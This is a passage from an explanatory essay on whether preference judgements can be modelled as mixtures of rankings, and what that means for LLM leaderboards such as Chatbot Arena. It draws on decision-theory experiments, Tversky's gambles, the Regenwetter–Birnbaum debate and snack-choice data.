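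People can construct their preferences when asked and still be consistent. Gustafsson compares a person with complete preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum on request, and does so consistently. The consistency assumption could still hold for constructed preferences if people use the same procedure each time and it gives the same result. Researchers can measure whether it does by asking the same question twice.

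### Rating the same films again

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have several times asked people to rate the same items more than once. In a study Will Hill and colleagues reported in 1995, 22 people rated films twice, about six weeks apart. The correlation between the old and new ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect agreement apart from a change of scale. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, this correlation would mean that about 19% of pairs of films switched order.

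Dan Cosley and colleagues found less agreement in 2003. They asked 212 users of the film site MovieLens to rate 40 films again, often long after the first rating, and the new rating matched the old one about 60% of the time. They had chosen films that users had first rated in the middle of the scale, where ratings can move in either direction, so the figure probably understates consistency for films in general.

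In 2009, Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver asked 118 people to rate 100 films in three sittings. At least a day passed between the first two sittings and at least 15 days between the last two. The typical difference (root mean square) between a person's ratings of the same film ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 on a five-star scale, depending on which two sittings were compared and how the researchers treated films that a person had rated only once.

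These are ratings, not comparisons, and somebody who marks every film half a star lower on a gloomy day has not changed their ranking. But the figures give an idea of how often comparisons might go wrong. If each rating is a fixed opinion plus an independent, normally distributed error, and errors of this size also affect comparisons, two films that are really one star apart would come out in the wrong order 4% to 11% of the time, and two films half a star apart 18% to 27% of the time. Such inconsistency is common between close options and fairly rare between distant ones, much as a gradual version of Luce's threshold would suggest.

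The studies can't show whether people have a fixed opinion that they report with errors, because a person who forms a slightly different opinion at each sitting would produce the same data. Memory also complicates the results, because someone who remembers yesterday's rating may repeat it without reconsidering.

### The case for assuming a ranking anyway

Davidson and colleagues did not expect their axioms to match ordinary thinking closely. They thought a formal system is useful mainly because it lets people restate problems, and noted that economists had already predicted some behaviour with axioms like theirs. The consistency assumption can be defended in a similar way. Assuming that each user has a ranking lets us define what it means for a leaderboard to ignore a minority, including whose wishes it ignores, and check whether it does.

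The ranking closest to a user's answers may describe the user's considered view better than the answers themselves do. Many people who discover a cycle in their own choices would want to correct it, and the money-pump argument suggests that they would be right to. This reasoning applies to cycles but not to ties and hard comparisons, where the user has made no mistake and a strict ranking adds an order that the user never had.

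How much harm the errors do depends on what the method measures. Suppose 70% of users prefer x to y, and each answer is wrong one time in ten. The recorded share is then 66%, still a clear majority. Local stability is more sensitive to errors because it compares a share of users with a fixed limit, which is 20% for a committee of five. If 15% of users prefer some outsider to every member, that outsider doesn't violate local stability. But if users make errors at the same rate when they compare the outsider with their favourite member, the recorded share is 22%, and the method reports a false violation. Taking the majority of three answers would lower the share to about 17%, but only if the errors are random.

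## How hidden types turn changing preferences into fixed ones

Some votes that look like errors reflect real preferences. A user who prefers model a's computer code and model b's letters will vote for a on one task and b on the other. Haghtalab and colleagues account for such users by including the task in the latent type. Each type has a fixed ranking, so a user whose preferences seem to change has moved to a different type. This idea is much older than language models, and it works only under certain conditions.

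### From users to pairs of user and task

The construction has three steps:

1. Replace each user i with several pairs (i, c), one for every context c in which that user answers questions. In what follows, c is a task.
2. Give each pair a strict ranking of its own.
3. Give each pair a weight equal to its share of the questions, and add up the weights of all the pairs that have the same ranking.

The result is a mixture of rankings, or a probability distribution over strict rankings. The chance that x beats y is the total weight of the rankings that put x above y. Haghtalab and colleagues also describe their population as a distribution over rankings, so their mathematics still applies, unchanged, if each "user" is a pair. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI alignment, similarly gives each user a separate ranking of responses for each prompt.

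Take a single user who has three tasks, all equally frequent, and ranks models a, b and c differently for each.

| Task | Ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a, b, c | a | b | a |
| Letters | b, c, a | b | b | c |
| Summaries | c, a, b | a | c | c |

Model a beats b on two of the three tasks, b beats c on two, and c beats a on two. Someone who saw the votes but not the tasks would conclude that this user tends to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The user's preferences would look intransitive, although the ranking for each task is transitive.

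A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would miss the user's preferences entirely. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when all pairs are equally common, such a fit orders the options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats another. Here each model beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other two thirds of the time, so all three have the same Borda count. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore predicts a 50% chance in every pair, even though the user has a clear favourite on every task.

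### A person, a task or a passing state

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. In their examples, z can be the identity of the person who answers, the criterion they apply, the day of the week, or random error in judgement. The formula is the same in every case, even though some hidden contexts last much longer than others. A person's identity lasts for years, a task may last an hour, and a passing state may end after one answer.

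The oldest version, which concerned passing states, is what economists now call a random utility model. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927 while studying how people judge physical stimuli. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes it as a person drawing a scale of values at random and choosing the option with the highest value. In Thurstone's simplest case, each option's value follows a normal distribution around its own mean. If the means of two options are one standard deviation apart and the values are independent, the option with the higher mean is chosen 76% of the time. The option with the higher mean is always chosen in more than half of comparisons, so this model can't produce the three-task user, whose majorities form a cycle.

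Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (published as a book chapter in 1960), used orderings instead of normal distributions. In their procedure, a person has a set of orderings in mind, with any probabilities, and draws a new one for each comparison. According to *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020), they also showed that, under certain conditions, a random utility model fits a set of choices if and only if some distribution over rankings does. Random values put the options in an order, and scoring each option as minus the number of options above it turns an order back into values. For example, the ranking a, b, c becomes 0, −1 and −2.

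In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the same mathematics for differences between people. He pointed out that a person who draws new values for every choice is "formally equivalent" to a population whose members have different but fixed values, provided the researcher picks people at random and offers each of them a single choice. In an article for Access Magazine, he explained that such a population produces probabilities because the costs and other features of the options set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on either side of it choose differently. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts McFadden with psychologists, who regarded individual choice as random in itself. He treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the researcher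 doesn't know.

The latent type of Haghtalab and colleagues belongs to McFadden's side of this history, since every answer is deterministic once the type is known. The older reading survives in Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, which builds on a 1995 theory by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in which each individual draws an ordering at random for every decision. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) objects that it is not obvious why such an individual should be called rational, even if the model is reasonable for a population. Reading the type as a person doing a task answers this objection, because the ranking then changes for a reason. But it doesn't help with McFadden's proviso about single choices, which matters because each user answers many questions during elicitation.

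### How long the type lasts

Suppose the three-task user compares a with b, b with c and c with a. If the task stays the same, all three answers come from one row of the table, so they can't form a cycle. If each question comes with a new task drawn at random, the user chooses a, then b, then c with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and gives the three opposite answers with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Both sets of answers form cycles, so a third of sessions contain one, compared with a quarter if the user tossed a coin for every answer. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) uses the same three rankings and proves that no other distribution over rankings of three options produces cycles more often.

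| What the three answers fit | Same task throughout | New task for each question |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking for code | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| The ranking for letters | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| The ranking for summaries | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| Some other ranking | 0% | 22.2% |
| A cycle | 0% | 33.3% |

The cycles at least show that something is wrong. In another 22% of sessions with changing tasks, the three answers fit a consistent ranking that the user doesn't have for any task, and the error can't be detected from those answers.

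A knockout search for the user's favourite model goes wrong without any visible sign when the task changes between comparisons. If it compares a with b and then the winner with c, it reports c in 5/9 of sessions (56%), although c is the favourite on only a third of the tasks. The model that enters last has an advantage because the task that made its opponent win the first comparison has probably changed by the second. If the task stays the same throughout a session, the knockout correctly reports each model a third of the time.

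Real users will often fall between these cases. If the user keeps the same task after each question with probability 90% and otherwise draws one of the three at random, 4.3% of sessions contain a cycle. If the probability is 50%, 19% do. A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence that the type has lasted. Rubinstein and Segal make a related point about people who draw a fresh impression of each option every time they make a comparison. These people have no lasting preferences, but at most 8/27 of their sets of three answers form a cycle. Mostly orderly choices therefore don't show that somebody has a transitive ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

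The construction therefore requires the type to stay the same across all the questions whose answers the method links. We can't tell from separate votes whether it does, again because of McFadden's equivalence. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises methods that average over the hidden context for losing "persistent annotator identity". But if the hidden context includes the task, knowing who answered doesn't establish that the type stayed the same.

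A site could keep a user's type the same across several answers by asking for several comparisons on one task before the user moves to another. This requires more questions, since sorting 20 models by insertion for each of three tasks takes up to 207 answers instead of 69. If the method treats every prompt as a new context, a user who votes once on each of twelve prompts has twelve types with one answer each. The method then can't use transitivity to infer any other preferences, because that requires at least two answers from the same ranking.

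### The task and the options on screen

A mixture of rankings also assumes that the chance of each type is the same whichever options the user sees. McFadden sets this out for three options, which have six possible rankings. If q(abc) is the share of the ranking a, b, c, and so on, then

P(a beats b) = q(abc) + q(acb) + q(cab)

P(b beats c) = q(abc) + q(bac) + q(bca)

P(c beats a) = q(bca) + q(cab) + q(cba).

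The same six shares have to satisfy all three equations, so some combinations of percentages are impossible. The triangle inequality caps the sum of the three chances at 2. For the three-task user, q(abc), q(bca) and q(cab) are one third each and the other shares are zero.

If the shares could differ from pair to pair, the limit would disappear. Suppose the user thinks of code when comparing a and b, of letters when comparing b and c, and of summaries when comparing c and a. The user then chooses a, b and c respectively, which forms a cycle in every session, even though each choice comes from a transitive ranking. One could restore fixed rankings by adding the pair to the label, so that a type is a user doing a task and comparing a particular pair. But each such type answers only one question, and we can't infer anything about other pairs from its answer. Davidson and colleagues' proposal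 to treat the same option at two times as two different options had the same drawback.

Arena's procedure partly protects against this. A user writes the first prompt before seeing any answers, and Haghtalab and colleagues note that Arena's method of choosing pairs ignores who the user is. The task behind a first vote therefore doesn't depend on which models are paired. But if a user asks the same two models a follow-up question before voting, that question may depend on the models' earlier answers.

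Missing votes can cause the same problem even if the user's preferences are unaffected. Suppose the three-task user finds a and b so poor at letters that the user leaves without voting whenever the two are compared on a letter. The recorded votes between a and b then come only from code and summaries, where a always wins. Votes on the other two pairs still split two thirds to one third. The three chances now add up to 2.33, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

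Random utility models may also fail when people don't consider all the options available to them, according to *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021). A voter comparing answers from two models may read both when they are short but only the first when they are long, and in the second case the voter is not applying any ranking of the two models.

### Counting tasks or counting people

Even when types last and don't depend on the options, the result describes user–task pairs. Suppose every user ranks model f first on 30% of their tasks and last on the other 70%, and a leaderboard's top four are a, b, c and d. Local stability allows at most a quarter of the population to prefer an outside model to all four. If the population consists of user–task pairs, 30% of it prefers f, so the leaderboard violates local stability with a ratio of 1.2. If it consists of people, and a person prefers one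 model to another overall when they rank it higher on most of their tasks, nobody prefers f to any of the four and the ratio is zero.

Suppose instead that 30% of people rank f first on every task and the rest always rank it last. The mixture of rankings can be the same as before, but f's supporters are now a minority whom the leaderboard never serves. In the first population, the leaderboard serves everyone well on most tasks and badly on some. The second population resembles the polarised one that Haghtalab and colleagues use to argue for their method. Once types include the task, the guarantee no longer distinguishes the two populations.

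The right count depends on how people use the leaderboard. A reader who picks a different model for each job benefits from finding f near the top, so counting types seems reasonable. Someone who pays for one subscription needs a model that is good overall, so counting people matters more.

Counting people requires an overall ranking for each person, which may not exist. On most tasks, the three-task user prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so majority voting among the tasks gives a cycle. Averaging the positions gives a tie, because each model comes first once, second once and third once. If code matters more to the user than the other two tasks together, then a, b, c is a sensible overall ranking, but the votes don't record how much each task matters. The number of requests may not reflect this either, since a person may ask for fifty jokes and one piece of tax advice and care mainly about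 the tax advice.

Another problem is that Haghtalab and colleagues weighted the types in their Arena-based simulation by votes, so people who vote often count for more. If programmers are 10% of users but vote six times as often as other users, they cast 40% of the votes. A faction too small to violate local stability when types are weighted by people can therefore violate it when they are weighted by votes.

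### A short list of types

A separate ranking for every user–task pair would leave very few answers per ranking, so practical methods restrict the types in some way. The simplest restriction is to assume a small number of types, each with its own ranking. Suppose the three rankings in the example are assumed to be the only possible ones, and the user is known to keep to one task. The first question can then compare a and b. If the user chooses b, the ranking must be b, c, a. If the user chooses a, a second question comparing b and c identifies the ranking. This takes 1.67 questions on average if the three rankings are equally likely, compared with 2.67 if all six rankings are possible and equally likely. However, the result can be wrong if the user's ranking is not on the list. A user whose ranking was a, c, b would choose a and then c, and the method would wrongly report c, a, b.

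*Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) uses such a list to choose treatments one after another while learning from the results, which computer scientists call a bandit problem. Each patient has a hidden state, such as a disease subtype, that determines which treatments suit the patient better than others, but not by how much. Two patients with the same subtype may agree on which treatment is best but give the same treatment different ratings because they differ in their tolerance of pain. The method needs to know only the possible orders of the treatments, whereas earlier methods needed the distribution of ratings for every state. It still learns from ratings rather than pairwise answers.

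The list must be much shorter than the list of all possible orders. Otherwise, as Mwai and colleagues point out, the problem is about as hard as it would be without hidden states. The patient's state must also stay the same from one treatment to the next, which is more plausible for a disease subtype than for a chatbot user's current task. Mwai and colleagues mention other researchers who let the hidden state change over time.

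### Using the prompt

A task does not have to stay hidden, because Arena records the prompt with each vote and a method can let the scores depend on it. The obvious way is to divide the votes into categories and rank the models in each, but narrow categories contain few votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of the prompts. It estimates that collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would take around a million votes in total.

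They instead trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley–Terry score for each competing model. They replaced the part of the network that normally predicts text with one that outputs the scores, then trained the network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. Votes on one prompt therefore also affect the scores for similar prompts, and the system can rank the models for a prompt nobody has submitted.

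Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of the training data. A single leaderboard predicted these votes better than giving every outcome the same probability, and the best prompt-based leaderboard improved on the single one by several times as much. This is strong evidence that the ranking of models varies with the prompt. Individual users' rankings could still be fixed, because different people write different prompts, and a prompt may reveal something about its author as well as the task.

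Frick and colleagues can combine the scores over one person's past prompts into a personal leaderboard. They average the models' chances of winning over those prompts and fit a single set of scores to the averages. For the three-task user, this would again produce a three-way tie if the gaps between first, second and third place were the same on every task. A router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score for it, avoids this problem because it doesn't need an overall ranking. Frick and colleagues' router came first on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. Their theory of the best router still assumes that a Bradley–Terry model holds for each prompt, and they note that the result would fail if preferences on a prompt were intransitive.

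*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses a simpler formula, in which each model's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of measured prompt features, such as length or subject. In an example with five models from a dataset of about 55,000 Arena comparisons, the estimated ranking changed as prompts got longer. The estimates also became more uncertain, and for long prompts the data no longer supported a definite order among several models. The method then reports a partial order instead of a strict ranking.

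The features have to capture what matters about the task. With length as the only feature, each model's score is a straight line, and two straight lines cross at most once. Suppose the three-task user's code prompts are short, letters are longer and summaries are longest. Model a would have to score above b for code, below b for letters and above b again for summaries, which would require the lines to cross twice. If the tasks had a different order of length, another pair of models would have the same problem. Adding the subject as a feature would solve it, as would allowing curves, which Avelar Menendez and colleagues mention as an extension.

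### Blending types

Neither of these prompt-based methods has a term for the user, so two people who submit the same prompt get the same ranking, and any disagreement between them counts as noise. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also allows for differences between people. It starts from psychologist Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, in which each person has an ideal in mind and tends to prefer the option closer to it. PAL builds each user's ideal by blending a few shared prototypes, with weights specific to that user.

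A blend of prototypes can produce a ranking that none of the prototypes has. Suppose only length matters, and the two prototypes want answers of 100 and 500 words. Given answers of 150, 300 and 450 words, the first prototype prefers the shortest and the second prefers the longest. A user who is 60% the first prototype and 40% the second has an ideal length of 260 words, so they prefer the 300-word answer. A model with only these two discrete types would have to assign the user to one of them, and either choice would predict the wrong favourite.

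In one version of PAL, the prototypes are fixed points. In the other, each prototype is a function that takes the prompt and returns an ideal point, so the same user can want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. The user's weights on the prototypes stay the same when the task changes. The persistent type therefore describes a person again, and the method can link votes on different prompts as long as the prompt affects everyone through the same functions. The method needs to know which votes came from the same user, and it needs numerical representations of the prompts and answers. It also has to assume how many prototypes there are. It can learn a new user's weights only from that user's own votes, and Arena users usually cast few.

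## Which patterns of answers a mixture of rankings can fit

Even if a hidden type can include the task, the prompt and the user's mood, some vote percentages are impossible as long as the types don't depend on which pair is on the screen. A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle of majorities, as in the example of the user with three tasks, but only if the majorities are fairly small.

### The triangle inequality

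Any strict ranking of a, b and c makes either one or two of these statements true: a is above b, b is above c, c is above a. They can't be all true or all false, because either case would be a cycle. Two are true for the rankings abc, bca and cab, and one is true for each of the other three.

If we draw a ranking at random from a mixture, the average count is the sum of the three probabilities. With q(abc) again standing for the share of the ranking a, b, c, this gives

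P(a beats b) + P(b beats c) + P(c beats a) = 1 + q(abc) + q(bca) + q(cab).

The three shares add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. The sum is also at least 1, because the same limit applies to the reverse cycle.

The name comes from another way of writing the inequality:

P(c beats a) ≤ P(c beats b) + P(b beats a).

In any mixture of rankings, the share that put c above a is at most the share that put c above b plus the share that put b above a, because any ranking with c above a must also have c above b or b above a. This has the same form as the rule that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to her last class. If she is closer to the alumni center than to the library 90%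 of the time, and closer to the library than to the coffee shop 90% of the time, she can be closer to the coffee shop than to the alumni center at most 20% of the time. If she chose the coffee shop over the alumni center 30% of the time, ranking the places by distance could not explain her choices, however often she changed classrooms.

A cycle with two thirds in each pair has a sum of 2, which is the limit, and only the three-task user's mixture produces this cycle. A cycle with 70% in each pair has a sum of 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce it. Reaching 2.1 would require at least 10% of the sets of answers to be cyclic, since a cyclic set makes all three statements true.

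### Six options or more

With five options there are ten pairs, so we can write each of the 120 rankings as a list of ten zeros and ones, which is a point in ten-dimensional space. The probabilities that mixtures can produce fill the solid with these points as its corners, called the linear ordering polytope. The answers of a user who satisfies the consistency assumption are always at a corner. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities describe the solid completely, together with the requirements that each probability lies between 0 and 1 and that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1. There are 20 triangle inequalities for five options.

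With six or more options, percentages can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture. Suppose the options are a, b, c, x, y and z. Users are evenly split between a and x, between b and y, and between c and z. They are also evenly split between any two of a, b and c, and between any two of x, y and z. Everybody prefers x to b and c, y to a and c, and z to a and b. These percentages satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options. However, a user who prefers a to x must rank y above a, a above x and x above b, and so prefers y to b. By the same reasoning, this user prefers z to c. By symmetry, each user can hold at most one of the preferences a over x, b over y and c over z. The shares of users who hold them can therefore add up to at most 100%, but the even splits require 150%.

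The number of such conditions grows quickly with the number of options. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion to the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, a complete description needs 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. A computer can instead search for a mixture that reproduces a particular set of percentages, but 20 models have far too many possible rankings to list. Researchers therefore usually test small groups of options. If one group fails, no mixture fits the whole set, but the whole set can fail even if every group passes.

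### Stochastic transitivity and Bradley–Terry

Other conditions on the percentages are older or better known. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least half of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c more often than the smaller of the other two percentages, unless all three are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least as often as the larger of the two.
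- The Bradley–Terry model determines exactly how often a beats c.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a beating b, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal the difference between their scores. Going round a cycle, the differences cancel:

(uₐ − u_b) + (u_b − u_c) + (u_c − uₐ) = 0.

The log-odds must therefore add up to zero around every cycle. In the two-thirds cycle, each pair has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three add up to about 2.08.

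| a over b | b over c | a over c | Bradley–Terry | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 84% | 58% | 61% | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | no | no | no | no | no |

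The two-thirds cycle in the fifth row violates the Bradley–Terry model and even weak stochastic transitivity, but a mixture fits it. The fourth row satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture fits it. So neither condition implies the other, as *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out. That paper applies both tests to the choices of language models.

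A mixture of rankings can reproduce any Bradley–Terry percentages, because adding suitable random noise to the scores and sorting the options gives a random ranking with those percentages. Data that rule out every mixture therefore rule out Bradley–Terry too. Moderate stochastic transitivity also guarantees that a mixture fits, but only for up to five options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example with seven options that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but that no mixture can reproduce.

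The fourth row might arise if a and c are hard to compare. Nearly everyone can tell that a is better than b and that b is better than c, but a and c differ in so many ways that people partly guess. Si calls this comparison difficulty. If everyone answers from a ranking, no mix of users or tasks can produce these percentages.

### Tversky's gambles

*Intransitivity of Preferences*, published by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, reported an experiment designed to produce cycles. It used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a later version with prizes in 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances differed by only 1/24, but the better chance when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next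 but prefer the last to the first, much like Mr. S. and his three jobs.

Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they had seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary session. Each chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. He took a person to prefer one gamble to another if they chose it more than half of the time. For some people, these preferences formed cycles.

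This was a test of weak stochastic transitivity, which a person can fail without ever having a cyclic preference. The statistics were also faulty, and when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne recalculated them in 1985, only one of the violations was significant. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, have since reviewed six replications of the task and found that many individuals do violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. But these violations alone don't rule out a mixture of rankings.

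Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight participants violated at least one, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), while another was close (p = 0.05 after rounding). Counting violations would have been misleading, because one participant violated six of the 20 inequalities by so little that a departure this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

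They also ran a new experiment with 18 undergraduates whom they had not selected for being prone to cycles. It used three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, five that all paid $8.80 on average, and five with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair within each set, and at the end played one of their chosen gambles for real.

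This produced 54 sets of percentages, three per student. According to the individual results, 36 sets satisfied every triangle inequality without any allowance for chance (the paper's text gives 23). Only two sets departed significantly from a mixture, no more than expected by chance, and both came from the same student. The companion paper found that 49 of the 54 sets were compatible with both a mixture and weak stochastic transitivity. Cycles of majorities, which a mixture is especially useful for explaining, were therefore rare even with gambles meant to produce them.

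These results support transitivity but not stability, because the model lets a person draw a new ranking before every answer. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) used the same test on people with damage to a part of the brain involved in judging value, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices were unstable but still fitted a mixture of rankings.

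### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011) objects in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that percentages for separate pairs can't show whether a person's answers are transitive. Suppose someone compares three options in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds, the person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, and in the other 34 gives the opposite answers. Every round contains a cycle, but the data pass because the three percentages are 66% each and sum to 1.98. A person who held the rankings abc, bca and cab in about a third of the rounds each would have almost the same percentages. To tell these two people apart, one has to look at which answers came in the same round.

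This requires far more data. Five options form ten pairs, so each round has 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and 20 rounds reveal little about how common each pattern is. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore assume that all of a person's answers are independent, which leaves ten percentages to estimate, one for each pair. They put other choices between the questions to make this assumption more plausible.

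Birnbaum doubted that this had worked and checked the new data. If each answer came from an independent draw and the mixture never changed, answers from two rounds close together would be no more alike than answers from two rounds far apart. But for 15 of the 18 students, the answers were less similar the further apart the rounds were. If similarity were equally likely to rise or fall with distance, there would be only a 0.4% chance of seeing a decline in 15 or more of the 18 students. Birnbaum suggests that the students' preferences may have shifted as they gained experience with the gambles.

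Birnbaum then devised two more tests of independence, published in 2012. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) countered that the students' answers passed an established test, and that nobody knew how often Birnbaum's new tests would raise a false alarm. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum's answer, says they conceded that tests based on separate percentages give the wrong diagnosis in some of his hypothetical examples.

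Even if the answers were proven independent, the preferences behind them might not be transitive. Someone could make a new random choice between the two opposite cycles before each question, with probabilities of 66% and 34%. Their answers would be independent and would look exactly like answers from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit their data. They prefer the mixture of rankings because it is simple and restrictive, yet fits almost all of the data.

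Birnbaum instead assumes that a person's preferences, which may be cyclic, are fixed within each round, and that the person sometimes makes a mistake. If the same question appears twice in a round and each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10%. From this rate, one can work out how many of the observed cycles are likely to be mistakes.

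Birnbaum and a colleague applied the method to an experiment with gambles similar to Tversky's and estimated that only 1% of the 327 participants had cyclic preferences among three of the gambles. Of the 183 participants who answered most reliably, 77% had the same ranking and 9% had the opposite one. Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is little evidence of cyclic preferences, but his account is more favorable for elicitation. If people keep one ranking through a round of questions and make occasional errors, an elicitation method can link their answers and correct the errors by asking again.

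One student in the new experiment may be an exception. The student chose gamble B over A 80% of the time, C over B 85%, D over C 90% and A over D 80%. A ranking can agree with at most three of these four preferences, so in a mixture their probabilities can't add up to more than 3. The student's rates add up to 3.35, and the full cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. Regenwetter and colleagues' test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the student counted as consistent with a mixture. Birnbaum thought the cycle might be real, but warned that with several groups of four gambles, one may stand out by chance. Butler (2020) reports stronger evidence in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*. Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had found predictable cycles in an experiment published in 2018, and when Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his own method, the results generally supported their finding.

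### Snacks and distorted images

Si applied the triangle inequality to groups of people instead of individuals. In an experiment by John Clithero, 31 people each chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks 61% of the time (third row of the earlier table). Strong stochastic transitivity would require KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time.

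One could conclude that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare, but differences in taste are enough to explain the figures. Si gives a mixture that reproduces them:

- 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's third.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat third.
- 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's third.

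The snacks produced a cycle of majorities. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58%. These three shares add up to 1.74, well within the limit.

Si also analysed 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The table gives the share of all groups of three or five options whose percentages broke each condition.

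| Options | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three snacks | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Five snacks | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Three images | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Five images | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

There is separate evidence that people's tastes in the snacks differed and were steady. Clithero also asked the participants ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 never changed their answer to either question. Nine of these 26 always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. This supports persistent types more strongly than the fit of the percentages does, because it comes from asking the same people repeatedly.

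In the data on pairs, each person compared all 17 snacks, so one could also check directly whether each person's answers form a ranking. Combining the answers into percentages discards this information, which is Birnbaum's complaint. This check isn't possible for the images because the public data don't identify who gave which answer.

### Why data pass so easily

With three options, a mixture of rankings can reproduce two thirds of all combinations of percentages. The share falls to 25% for four options and 4.8% for five, so a test with five options is much more demanding. Weak stochastic transitivity allows 11.7% of the combinations for five options. Si notes that the mixture fits more of the real data even though it allows fewer combinations, which suggests that its success does not come only from flexibility.

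But real percentages are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. If no option beats another more than two thirds of the time, no three probabilities can add up to more than 2, so every triangle inequality holds. For up to five options, such percentages therefore always fit some mixture, however users chose their answers, even if they tossed coins.

Random errors make passing even easier, because they move percentages towards 50%. If one answer in ten is wrong, 70% becomes 66%, so a cycle with 70% in each pair has a sum of 1.98 instead of 2.1 and passes.

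Small samples also make violations hard to detect. Even without errors, a simple test at the 5% level would detect the 70% cycle only about one time in ten with 20 independent answers per pair. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 400 answers per pair. For an 80% cycle, 20 answers per pair would be enough about 69% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test rejects a false mixture 76.6% of the time, but this is an average over percentages chosen at random from the whole region outside the limits, much of which is far from the boundary.

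In Si's simulations of groups, cycles near the limit were also hard to detect. With 100 people answering ten questions each about three options, the test detected a cycle with 71% majorities in each pair about three quarters of the time, but one with 69% majorities only a third of the time. Detection was less likely when people repeated their first answer to a question, because the repeated answers added no information.

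## When the question itself changes the preference

A user's identity, task and mood are set before a question appears, so a hidden type can include them. The question itself may also change the preferences people express, for example when it adds a third option, when people are asked to name a price instead of choosing, or when the pair of options shown draws attention to a particular difference. A type that included these influences would have to change with the question, which a mixture of rankings does not allow.

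### Regularity

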